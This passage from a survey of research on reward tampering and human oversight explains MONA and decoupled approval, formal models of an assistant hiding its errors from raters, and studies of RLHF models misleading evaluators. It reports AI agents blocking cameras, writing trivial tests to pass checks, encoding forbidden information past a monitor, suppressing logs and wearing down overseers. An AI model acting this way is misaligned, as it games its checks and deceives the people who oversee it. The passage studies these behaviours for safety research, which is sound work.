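Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval and judging each step separately, not from decoupling. Agents trained this way had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they tampered when their route to the apples took them past one. Decoupling then removed most of this opportunistic tampering under the policy-gradient method and about half of it under Q-learning.

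The penalty for detected tampering did not help. The agent found a way to tamper that the detector missed, and used it in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detecting tampering.

### When tampering favours itself

The proof assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate and that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, an assistant might send its user a message arguing that such messages are helpful.

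In the numerical example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the query is about tampering. If both actions are equally likely, honest work averages 1 and tampering averages 5, so training reinforces tampering. More generally, tampering averages 10 times the fraction of the time the agent tampers, so honest work averages more only while that fraction is below 10%. Training will therefore tend to reduce tampering if the agent starts below 10% and increase it if the agent starts above. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough to begin with.

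Accurate approval is also harder to give for a query than for an action the supervisor has watched, because the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed. In the experiments, a program supplied the approval over roughly 100 million steps of simulated experience, which is more questions than people could answer.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simpler separation on two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When their grades for their own work determined their reward, the models raised the grades without becoming more accurate, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. Removing the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, but the models could still be significantly overconfident. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades anyway to influence whether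 it is deployed. Their experiment took self-grades out of the reward altogether, so it doesn't test the independent queries that the proof relies on.

### One step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is about tampering that takes several steps. In the storeroom, an agent might point a vent at the thermometer on Monday and turn down the cooling on Tuesday. The first step saves no electricity by itself, and the second would set off an alarm if the agent had skipped the first. An overseer who examined either step alone might see nothing wrong.

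Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such plans because it gives early steps credit for rewards that arrive later. If *r*₁ is the reward for the present step, it trains the agent to maximise

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

MONA trains each step to maximise

*r*₁ + approval of the present step,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The electricity the agent saves on Tuesday therefore gives Monday's change to the vent no credit. In a causal influence diagram of MONA, arrows still lead from a step to later rewards, but those rewards are not utility nodes for that step, so the agent gains nothing by influencing them.

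The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer judges each step useful. It might learn to order parts today for a repair next week, because the overseer understands why the parts will help.

### The blocked camera

The longest test uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera points along the row towards the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score with both boxes.

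Suppose the honest route takes 8 moves and the route that blocks the camera takes 20. The honest route earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 points and the blocking route earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera.

Now suppose MONA's overseer estimates how many points the agent can still earn if it does the task as intended from its current position. After a first move along the honest route, 7 moves remain and the estimate is 0.93. After a first move towards the blocking position, 9 moves remain on the honest route and the estimate is 0.91. MONA therefore reinforces the honest move. The overseer only has to judge that the other move is a detour, not recognise it as the start of a plan to block the camera.

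Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from data that the original researchers had released.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. Because the agent was already tampering when this training began, MONA did more than make the agent less likely to discover tampering.

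The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agents were trained to look, and blocking became more common as they looked further. But when the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed to look more than one step ahead to do the task well. This makes sense if a useful move and a detour differ by as little as 0.02 points. The designer has to choose a horizon long enough to make up for a poor overseer but too short for the agent to learn to tamper, without knowing how many steps tampering would take.

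### Two tests with language models

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each had two steps. In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a working sort, and across the whole task it did better than the ordinarily trained model on tests the researchers had withheld.

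In the second test, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from that summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its summary in a way the monitor did not recognise. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.

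Both training methods used the same rewards in these tests. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first, so the result can't be due to MONA having a better-informed overseer.

### Why the overseer must not wait for the result

If an overseer's approval of a step depends on how the step turned out, tampering that improves the apparent result also increases the approval, even though seeing the result might seem to help the overseer judge the step. In the extreme case, the overseer waits and passes on the final reward, and MONA becomes ordinary training.

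Farquhar and colleagues found that even a partial dependence could cause problems. In the loan test, they had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as approval. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its later step, but it learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

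A prediction market, where traders bet on how well a step will turn out, has a similar weakness. Traders who noticed the hidden information would bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they had bet that way.

This restriction is awkward for everyday tasks, where people normally correct a mistaken judgement by looking at what happened. In a discussion of the blog post *MONA* by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah suggests that when an agent uses a computer, its overseer should see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. The overseer could then approve a step that corrects a mistake.

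### What MONA costs

MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary training. In the camera test, it delivers one box instead of two. In the loan test, where a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, an agent that relies on the applicant's finances can average only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that uses nationality can get close to 1. The designers preferred the lower-scoring behaviour in both cases, so the lower reward does not mean that MONA performed worse.

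The main drawback of MONA is that an agent may miss good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that leading players thought was a blunder but that proved brilliant. A MONA agent probably wouldn't have learned that move, because an overseer would have disapproved of it. Losing such moves would be pointless in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. The loss is easier to accept in tasks where a surprising plan might equally be a way of fooling the measurement.

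MONA can still do better than copying an expert. If approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from the position each step leads to, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. It can pick the best next step even when the expert would not have thought of it.

### Tampering within a single step

MONA does not prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately. In the programming experiment, some models wrote a separate answer for each known test, which takes only one step. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. More generally, they advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Step size matters more as agents become more capable, because an agent that can write and run a whole program in one step can block a camera and collect the reward in that same step.

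The agent also still gains by making its current step look better to the overseer than it is. If it convinces the overseer that pointing the vent at the thermometer will cool the room, MONA reinforces pointing it there.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't tamper over several steps, because each step might happen to look like the best one available. A model might also have acquired a goal of its own and choose a step that commits it to a longer plan. Although MONA gives it no reward for doing so, it doesn't remove the goal.

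Farquhar and colleagues thought in 2025 that developers probably didn't need MONA yet and should first improve their monitoring. Coding agents have since cheated often enough to weaken the argument for waiting, but MONA would not prevent the many cheats in which an agent just writes one special case into a program.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

MONA's near-perfect result with the camera relied on approval that the researchers had computed from an ideal solution. Heath replaced this with an overseer that learned from examples. One simple statistical model estimated how likely each move was to belong to intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to camera-blocking. The difference between the two estimates served as approval.

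The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it delivered a single box as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to tamper, so this is weak evidence of safety. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results come from a single run. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to exploit mistakes in the overseer. The experiment doesn't establish how good a learned overseer has to be.

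### How the methods compare

Decoupled approval already contains most of MONA. Both rely on a judgement of where each action leads, and both train on one step at a time. Decoupled approval adds the independent query. MONA keeps the task's own immediate reward alongside the approval, and it does not assume that tampering affects all answers equally.

The experiments show why a developer might want both methods. The REALab agents that learned from approval of their own actions were close to MONA agents, and they still moved a block when they came across one. Moving it brought an immediate reward, so independent queries protected against it but a one-step horizon didn't. In the camera test, blocking the view lets the agent collect a second reward later but doesn't falsify the approval. Independent queries would therefore have nothing to cancel, and the short horizon has to remove the gain. Neither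 paper tested independent queries on a language model.

Both methods change what training rewards, and neither can detect tampering in a finished system. The low tampering rates come from toy worlds in which researchers could compare the feedback with the truth. A developer who uses either method on a real agent still needs another way to check the result. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to release an agent. In their experiments, a detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to evade it. This is a good reason to keep such a detector out of training.

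## An installer that hides its error messages: two formal models of what the human sees

Decoupled approval and MONA both need a supervisor who judges the agent's actions correctly, which is hard for someone who sees only part of what the agent did. In two papers, overlapping groups of researchers work out the consequences mathematically. Both papers use the example of an AI assistant that installs software while its user sees only the log.

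Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show that an assistant trained on people's ratings can learn to hide its errors. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, analyse an assistant that has exactly the same goal as its user. It reveals its errors but sometimes has good reason to hide other things.

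### What a silent log is worth

In the rating model, the assistant first installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on Nvidia graphics cards. If it tries, it can leave the error messages on or suppress them. The *return* is the total reward for the whole task.

| What happens after the driver | What the log shows about CUDA | True return |
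|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | Nothing | 1 |
| CUDA installs, with errors on or suppressed | A success message | 11 |
| CUDA fails with errors on | An error message | −4 |
| CUDA fails with errors suppressed | Nothing | −4 − *r* |

The number *r* is an extra penalty that reflects how much the user dislikes concealment. The top and bottom rows produce the same log, so a rater who sees no mention of CUDA has to guess which one happened. If the rater gives a hidden failure the probability *p*, the return looks like

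(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−4 − *r*) = 1 − *p*(5 + *r*).

Lang and colleagues assume that raters compare pairs of logs and usually prefer the one with the higher apparent return. Ordinary RLHF treats these comparisons as if the raters had seen everything. Given enough of them, it trains the assistant to maximise the average apparent return instead of the average true return. (This result assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

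Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and *r* is 1.

| Policy | True average return | Apparent return if *p* = 10% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Install with errors on | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Leaving the errors on is always the best policy. But training selects it only when raters are very suspicious of a silent log. Compared with stopping, a visible failure costs 5 points, while a hidden failure costs *p*(5 + *r*) in the rater's estimate. Hiding errors therefore pays when

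*p* < 5/(5 + *r*).

With *r* at 1, the threshold is 83%. If users hated concealment enough to put *r* at 20, suspicion above 20% would remove the incentive to hide. A rater who never suspects anything rewards hiding no matter how large *r* is. The threshold doesn't depend on how often CUDA fails. When the researchers trained an assistant on ratings from a simulated person, its behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

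The rater's suspicion is fixed in this model. Someone who knew that the assistant always suppressed errors would recognise every silent log as a failed installation. More generally, if raters knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent return would equal the average true return. Lang and colleagues consider such raters unrealistic. Such raters would also hardly need the log, since they could work out the average return without it.

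### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Write *G* for the true return of a sequence of events and *G*ₒ for its apparent return. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the rater overrates the events, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which the rater underrates them:

*E*⁺ = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*),

*E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ).

Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy might lead to, then compare the trained policy with the truly best one. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a larger average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the best policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a smaller average underestimation error and a lower true return, which means it gives up true return to reduce how much people underestimate it.

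Their main theorem concerns cases where training on partial observations selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to the raters. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any sequence of events,

*G*ₒ − *G* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

The trained policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so the average gap between the two must be larger for it. The gap can grow only if the average *E*⁺ rises or the average *E*⁻ falls. A rise in *E*⁺ together with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a fall in *E*⁻ together with the lower true return is overjustification.

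The assistant that suppresses error messages is a case of deceptive inflation. If the rater's suspicion is 50%, each hidden failure looks 3 points better than it is. Half the attempts fail, so the average overestimation error is 1.5 points, compared with zero when error messages are shown.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because more information usually seems better. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it to make a good impression, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

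The installer can make the same mistake. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, and raters are 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which has a true return of 1, but the raters estimate that return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with error messages visible has a true return of −2.5, which the raters estimate correctly, so training selects it. The raters' suspicion of silent logs, which prevents concealment in another case, here leads the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

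In a second example, no level of suspicion gives the right result. The assistant installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, an add-on called NumPy. Normal logging reports only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy leaves the same log as not trying. The assistant can also switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but clutters the log. A success is worth 5 points, or 4 with detailed logging, and a failure loses 1 point.

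If the installation works half the time, the best policy is to install quietly, which averages 2 points. Raters who are more than 30% confident that silence means success teach the assistant to skip NumPy, since it gets the credit without risking a visible error. Less confident raters teach it to use detailed logging, which averages 1.5 points. Training never selects the quiet installation, because skipping NumPy always looks better to the raters.

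### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

These failures arise partly because the training program is designed as if raters saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what the program could learn if it had an exact model of what raters believe on seeing each log. It could then treat a good rating for a silent log as approval of what the rater thought had happened.

Lang and colleagues tested training that accounts for the rater's beliefs on four versions of the two examples in which ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. It found the best policy in three, which were both NumPy cases and the version where CUDA had only a 10% chance of installing. In that CUDA version, the assistant learned to stop, but Lang and colleagues attributed this to luck because the ratings did not contain enough information to guarantee it. In the remaining case, the assistant still suppressed its errors.

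The difficulty is that a successful installation of CUDA looks the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers both equally likely. Ratings then reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Each is really worth 10 points, but the ratings would be the same if a success with errors suppressed were worth 20 and one with errors on were worth nothing. Under those values, and leaving out the point for the driver, an even chance of success would give

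errors suppressed: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−6) = 7,

errors on: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5.

An assistant trained on these values would hide its errors even though the program had modelled the rater perfectly. More ratings of the same logs wouldn't help, since each rating depends only on the average.

Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the *ambiguity*. If *B* is the table of probabilities that the rater assigns to each sequence of events after seeing each log, the apparent returns are *B* · *G*. Adding *G*′ to the true return leaves every rating unchanged if

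*B* · *G*′ = 0.

The ambiguity contains every *G*′ that satisfies this equation and that some reward function could produce. In the NumPy example only *G*′ = 0 qualifies, which is why the correction worked there. When there is no ambiguity, a small mistake in the assumed beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred return. Lang and colleagues also construct a case with ambiguity where the correction can backfire, because a return function that fits all the ratings leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

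### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling a rater's beliefs about *features*, the general properties that people care about, because no rater holds a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. In their model, the value of a piece of work is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes or dislikes it. The person's rating is the same sum, but with the features they believe are present.

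One of their examples concerns computer code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A reviewer rates four samples, believing that none contains a vulnerability, although one does. The ratings therefore don't show how much the reviewer dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits them just as well as one that penalises vulnerabilities.

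Adding a fifth sample, with a vulnerability that the reviewer does notice, solves the problem. Suppose the reviewer scores this sample −8 and the one with the missed vulnerability 2, and believes the two are otherwise alike. The difference shows that the reviewer values a vulnerability at −10. The program can then correct the value of the misjudged sample from 2 to −8, even though the reviewer still hasn't noticed its vulnerability.

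In general, the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the feature combinations that reviewers believe they have seen can produce every combination that can really occur. Reviewers can be wrong about individual samples, but they need to have recognised each important feature in at least one.

However, this correction is hard to apply because the program has to be told that the misjudged sample contains a vulnerability and that the reviewer missed it. Something other than the reviewer therefore has to find the vulnerability. This is the same problem as in the example of the diamond in the vault, where people needed information that only the AI had.

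Lang and Forré's partial answer is that the program doesn't need the reviewer's exact list of features. It can use a larger model that *covers* the true one, meaning the larger model can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can. If the larger model leaves no ambiguity about the values, it yields the right ones. They propose building such a model from the internal states of large AI models, where earlier research has found many human concepts that simple formulas can extract. The proposal is theoretical, and a model with more features needs more varied ratings to remove the ambiguity.

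Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended agent tasks. They instead train a monitor alongside the agent to examine the full record, and a fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations. Raters can also misjudge an assistant because they mispredict the later consequences of its advice. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem.

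### An assistant with the user's own goal

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the assistant has to learn this during the game. In a *partially observable* assistance game, each sees only part of the world, and they may see different parts. Emmons and colleagues mostly study *optimal policy pairs*, the combinations of a human policy and an assistant policy that earn the highest average reward.

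The installer works on a remote machine with logging switched off. It can install CUDA without a log, or switch logging on first. The installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Not running it earns nothing.

Without a log, running the experiment yields 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the user should skip it and get 0. With a log, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. Logging therefore adds half a point on average, so the ideal assistant turns it on, even though the log will show half the time that the assistant failed.

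The log is worth most when the user is most unsure what to do. If the installation succeeds with probability *q*, the value of the log is

*q* − max(0, 3*q* − 2).

It peaks at two thirds of a point when *q* is two thirds, and falls to 0.2 points when *q* is 90%, because the user would then run the experiment anyway and usually be right.

In the rating model, the user's response to the log was the assistant's reward. Here the assistant behaves differently because an error message affects its reward through what the user does next. If it hides a failure, the user could run a doomed experiment, and both would lose 2 points. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant observes nothing the user doesn't, then in at least one optimal policy pair it never interferes with the user's observations.

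### A test for acts on the signal

That theorem needs an exact definition of interference. An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action that

1. has the same effect on the world,
2. earns the same immediate reward, and
3. gives the human more information, whatever the human does.

One observation gives more information than another if someone could reconstruct the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, but not the reverse. For example, a minute-by-minute log gives more information than a daily log because you can produce the daily log by deleting entries, but you can't recover the deleted entries from the daily log.

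The first two conditions are meant to separate acts on the signal from acts on the world. An assistant that reports less because it is busy with useful work isn't interfering, since reporting more would have changed what it achieved. The next table applies the definition to the agent that cools the chemical store.

| What the agent does | Is it interference? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs once a day instead of every minute | Yes | The store is the same and the operator knows less |
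| Replaces every logged value with 5 °C | Yes | The store is the same and the log carries no information |
| Logs every value exactly 6 °C too low | No | Adding 6 °C recovers the true reading |
| Cools only the air round the thermometer | Not in itself | The chemicals end up warmer than if the agent had cooled the whole room |
| Jams the thermometer at 5 °C for good | Depends on the model | The thermometer may count as part of the world that the agent has changed |

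The test works well for tampering with the channel, because an agent can usually alter a record without affecting anything else. The OpenAI agent that suppressed security alerts during a repair would meet the definition if it could have done the same repair with the alerts on. The test is much less useful for staging, because staging works by changing the world.

The third row shows that the definition measures lost information, not false beliefs. A technically complete log would badly mislead an operator who didn't know about the 6 °C shift. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" for a related reason. If people know the assistant's policy, interference makes them less certain, but their beliefs can stay calibrated, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

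The definition also ignores what the human already knows. Stopping a user from seeing the computer's Linux version a second time can count as interference, although the user has lost nothing. Emmons and colleagues regard such flaws as minor because they don't affect the theorems, but the flaws would cause false alarms if an overseer used the definition as a rule.

### Why an ideal assistant sometimes hides things

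A user asks for a list of CUDA versions. Ten versions exist, but only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The user sees which versions are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can't send messages, but it can pass on what it knows by removing versions from the list.

Suppose six versions are available and two of them are compatible. A user who picks at random from the full list has a one in three chance of a working installation. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the user is certain to succeed. Each removal meets the definition of interference, but every optimal policy pair in this game requires some removals. The user can treat the shortened list as if it were the full one, without needing to understand what the assistant is doing.

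The assistant has no reason to filter if it can tell the user which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant can send the user unlimited messages without penalty, some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions. Real messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them, so a short list can still be better than a full one with notes.

**To learn what the user wants.** A user is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around GPUs or CPUs, and a little about whether the CPUs come from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for the user.

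Today both computers have ordinary processors. If the assistant displays them correctly, the user's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If it falsely displays one as a graphics computer, the choice reveals which type they prefer. The right brand is worth 1 point today, and the right type is worth 10 points later. If the user is equally likely to prefer either brand and either type, the correct display earns 1 + 5 = 6 points on average, because the assistant has to guess the type later. The false display earns 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

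Using a false display to learn the user's preference is harder to defend than filtering a list, because the user makes a choice that isn't really on offer. It is also the easiest kind of interference to avoid, because the user could just state the preference. A channel from the assistant to the user isn't enough, since the user has the missing information, but with channels in both directions the assistant has no need to interfere. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant with many decisions to make can't keep asking, but that is a better reason to ask a few well-chosen questions than to use false displays.

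A user who makes mistakes has to choose between two settings for a command, and an assistant wants to help. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. The assistant can show either a full manual, which reveals which setting is better and by how much, or a short page, which reveals only which is better.

Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error in which people choose more reliably when more is at stake. If the user believes that the better setting is worth *d* points more, the chance of choosing it is

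1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. With *β* at 1, the results are as follows.

| What the user reads | Difference the user expects | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, when little is at stake | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when a lot is at stake | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, both cases together | 1 or 7 | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Short page | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

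The short page is slightly better than the long manual. It makes the user slightly less careful when a lot is at stake, but much more careful when little is. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include length. The short page's advantage comes entirely from not telling the user when the choice hardly matters.

The reason to interfere also depends on how error-prone the user is. With *β* at 0.5, the manual is better, 3.71 points to 3.52. Someone who makes many mistakes needs to know when a choice is important, so the model doesn't support the idea that confused people should get less information. If the user always chooses correctly, both pages earn 4 points and there is no reason to interfere.

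### How much to hide

Interference can also destroy information that only the user has. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of some products and can hide products before the user chooses.

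The table gives the average value of the chosen product, calculated from the rules of the game, in two extreme cases. The assistant sees its quality for two of the five products and hides those it expects to be worst.

| Products hidden | User who chooses at random | User who always picks the highest visible quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding four products makes the choice for the user, which helps someone who chooses at random but hurts someone who chooses well, for whom it is best to hide only one. In the simulations, the assistant had reason to hide more products when it had more private information, and when it had none, every product it hid lowered the average.

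### Judging the whole policy

A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the filtered list which versions work, which the full list wouldn't show. Each removal looks like a loss of information when considered separately, so Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if another one would have the same effects and rewards but leave the human better informed, given that the human knows which policy the assistant is following.

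Under this definition, every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere. The proof takes any optimal pair in which the assistant does interfere and replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one. The user can ignore the extra information and act as before, so the reward can't fall. This extends the classic result that free information never harms a single decision-maker.

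An ideal user can ignore information without any loss, but real people may not be able to. After reading the manual, the user who chooses between settings can't choose as carefully as if they had read only the short page. The theorem also allows the user to communicate through unnatural codes. For example, the user on the cluster could choose the first computer, whatever its brand, to mean "I prefer graphics processors". If people instead pick the computer they like best, or make random errors, the best assistant may have to interfere, even under the whole-policy definition.

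That definition is also very broad. If an assistant knows a door is locked, it could inform the user by visibly trying the handle, which would change nothing else. Failing to try the handle can therefore count as interference.

### When the assistant has another goal

A rule against withholding any information would forbid the filtered list and the short page, both of which help the user. It could also encourage overjustification, as when the assistant fills the log with unwanted proof. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they interfere and let users override it. An assistant could show the two compatible versions of CUDA, say that it has hidden four others, and offer a button to display them. In their model, a user who opened the full manual to check would lose only 0.07 points on average.

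The case for allowing any filtering depends on the assistant and the user having the same goal. Suppose developers reward an assistant for finishing quickly, and it removes the best compatible version because that one takes longest to install. The user sees a short list of versions that all work, just as before, and can't tell from the list that the best one is missing. An assistant trained on ratings may have such a goal without anyone choosing it, because its reward depends on how the log looks.

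The user's knowledge of the policy is also less secure. Calibrated beliefs require well-founded probabilities for the policies the assistant might be following, though not certainty about which one it is. People usually get these probabilities from the assistant's past behaviour or its description of what it does. Neither is reliable if the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if misdescribing itself earns more reward.

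A message channel has the same weakness. It removes the need to filter only if the assistant uses it to pass on what it knows. An assistant with another goal could use it to recommend the version that suits that goal. Lang and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that what people observe depends only on the state of the world. An assistant that can also describe its own work has more ways to influence a rating than their installer, which could only keep its errors out of the log.

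## Human reviewers who can be misled or worn down

An assistant that argues for its answers, or asks for permission fifty times a day, can directly sway or wear down the person overseeing it, even when every reading that person sees is accurate.

Suppose the storeroom's log correctly shows 14 °C and the operator still lets the agent carry on. The agent may have convinced the operator that the chemicals are safe up to 15 °C, which is a *false belief*. It may have persuaded the operator to care more about the electricity bill than about the chemicals, which is a *changed preference*. The operator may have clicked through so many harmless alerts that they ignore this one, which is *fatigue* and requires no persuasion. Or the operator may want to stop the agent but lack the password, the skill or the manager's backing, which is a *loss of practical power*.

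In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat the overseer as part of a computer system that someone might attack. They map who sends what to whom, then work through six standard types of attack, from stolen identities to overloaded servers. They list seven properties to protect. Three are the usual ones in computer security: confidentiality, integrity (correct data and functions) and availability. The other four are conditions for effective oversight: understanding what the AI does (*epistemic access*), being able to change it (*causal power*), being in command of one's own actions (*self-control*) and wanting to do the job properly (*fitting intentions*).

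| Effect on the reviewer | Property it mainly breaks | Related case in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Epistemic access | Undetected tampering makes the AI behave in ways its overseers don't expect |
| Changed preference | Fitting intentions | A bribe replaces the overseer's goals |
| Fatigue | Self-control | A tired overseer can't carry out the duties of the job |
| Loss of practical power | Causal power, often availability too | An attack on the network cuts overseers off from the AI |

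The second row goes slightly beyond the model, because Ditz and colleagues discuss bribery and coercion but not persuasion by an AI. Integrity matters most when an agent obtains an overseer's login. The agent's approvals then appear in the overseer's name, possibly without the overseer's knowledge. The threat model lists what could go wrong but not how likely it is, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

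### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF can give real people false beliefs. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. Evaluators then judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgements.

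| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more correct. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers about the stories with complete confidence. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained story model's made-up evidence was more believable, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test the students tried.

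A later re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakens the study considerably. They examined the code and found that the program supplying the reward for the story task never received the stories, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received stories cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. After they fixed these faults in one of the two story experiments and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was gaming its reward. Wen's side replied that the missing information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen whole stories either.

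The re-analysis did not repeat the human study, in which people did accept more wrong answers. The study still shows that a model can become more persuasive to real people when its reward can't distinguish truth from plausibility, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in a well-run training programme. In Wen and colleagues' own results, models trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less, which supports this reading. The re-analysis weakens the programming result less, though the training set-up also cut off around a third of those problems.

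*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that, after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, while unverified claims, empty rhetoric and evasive wording all became more common in a product-recommendation test.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

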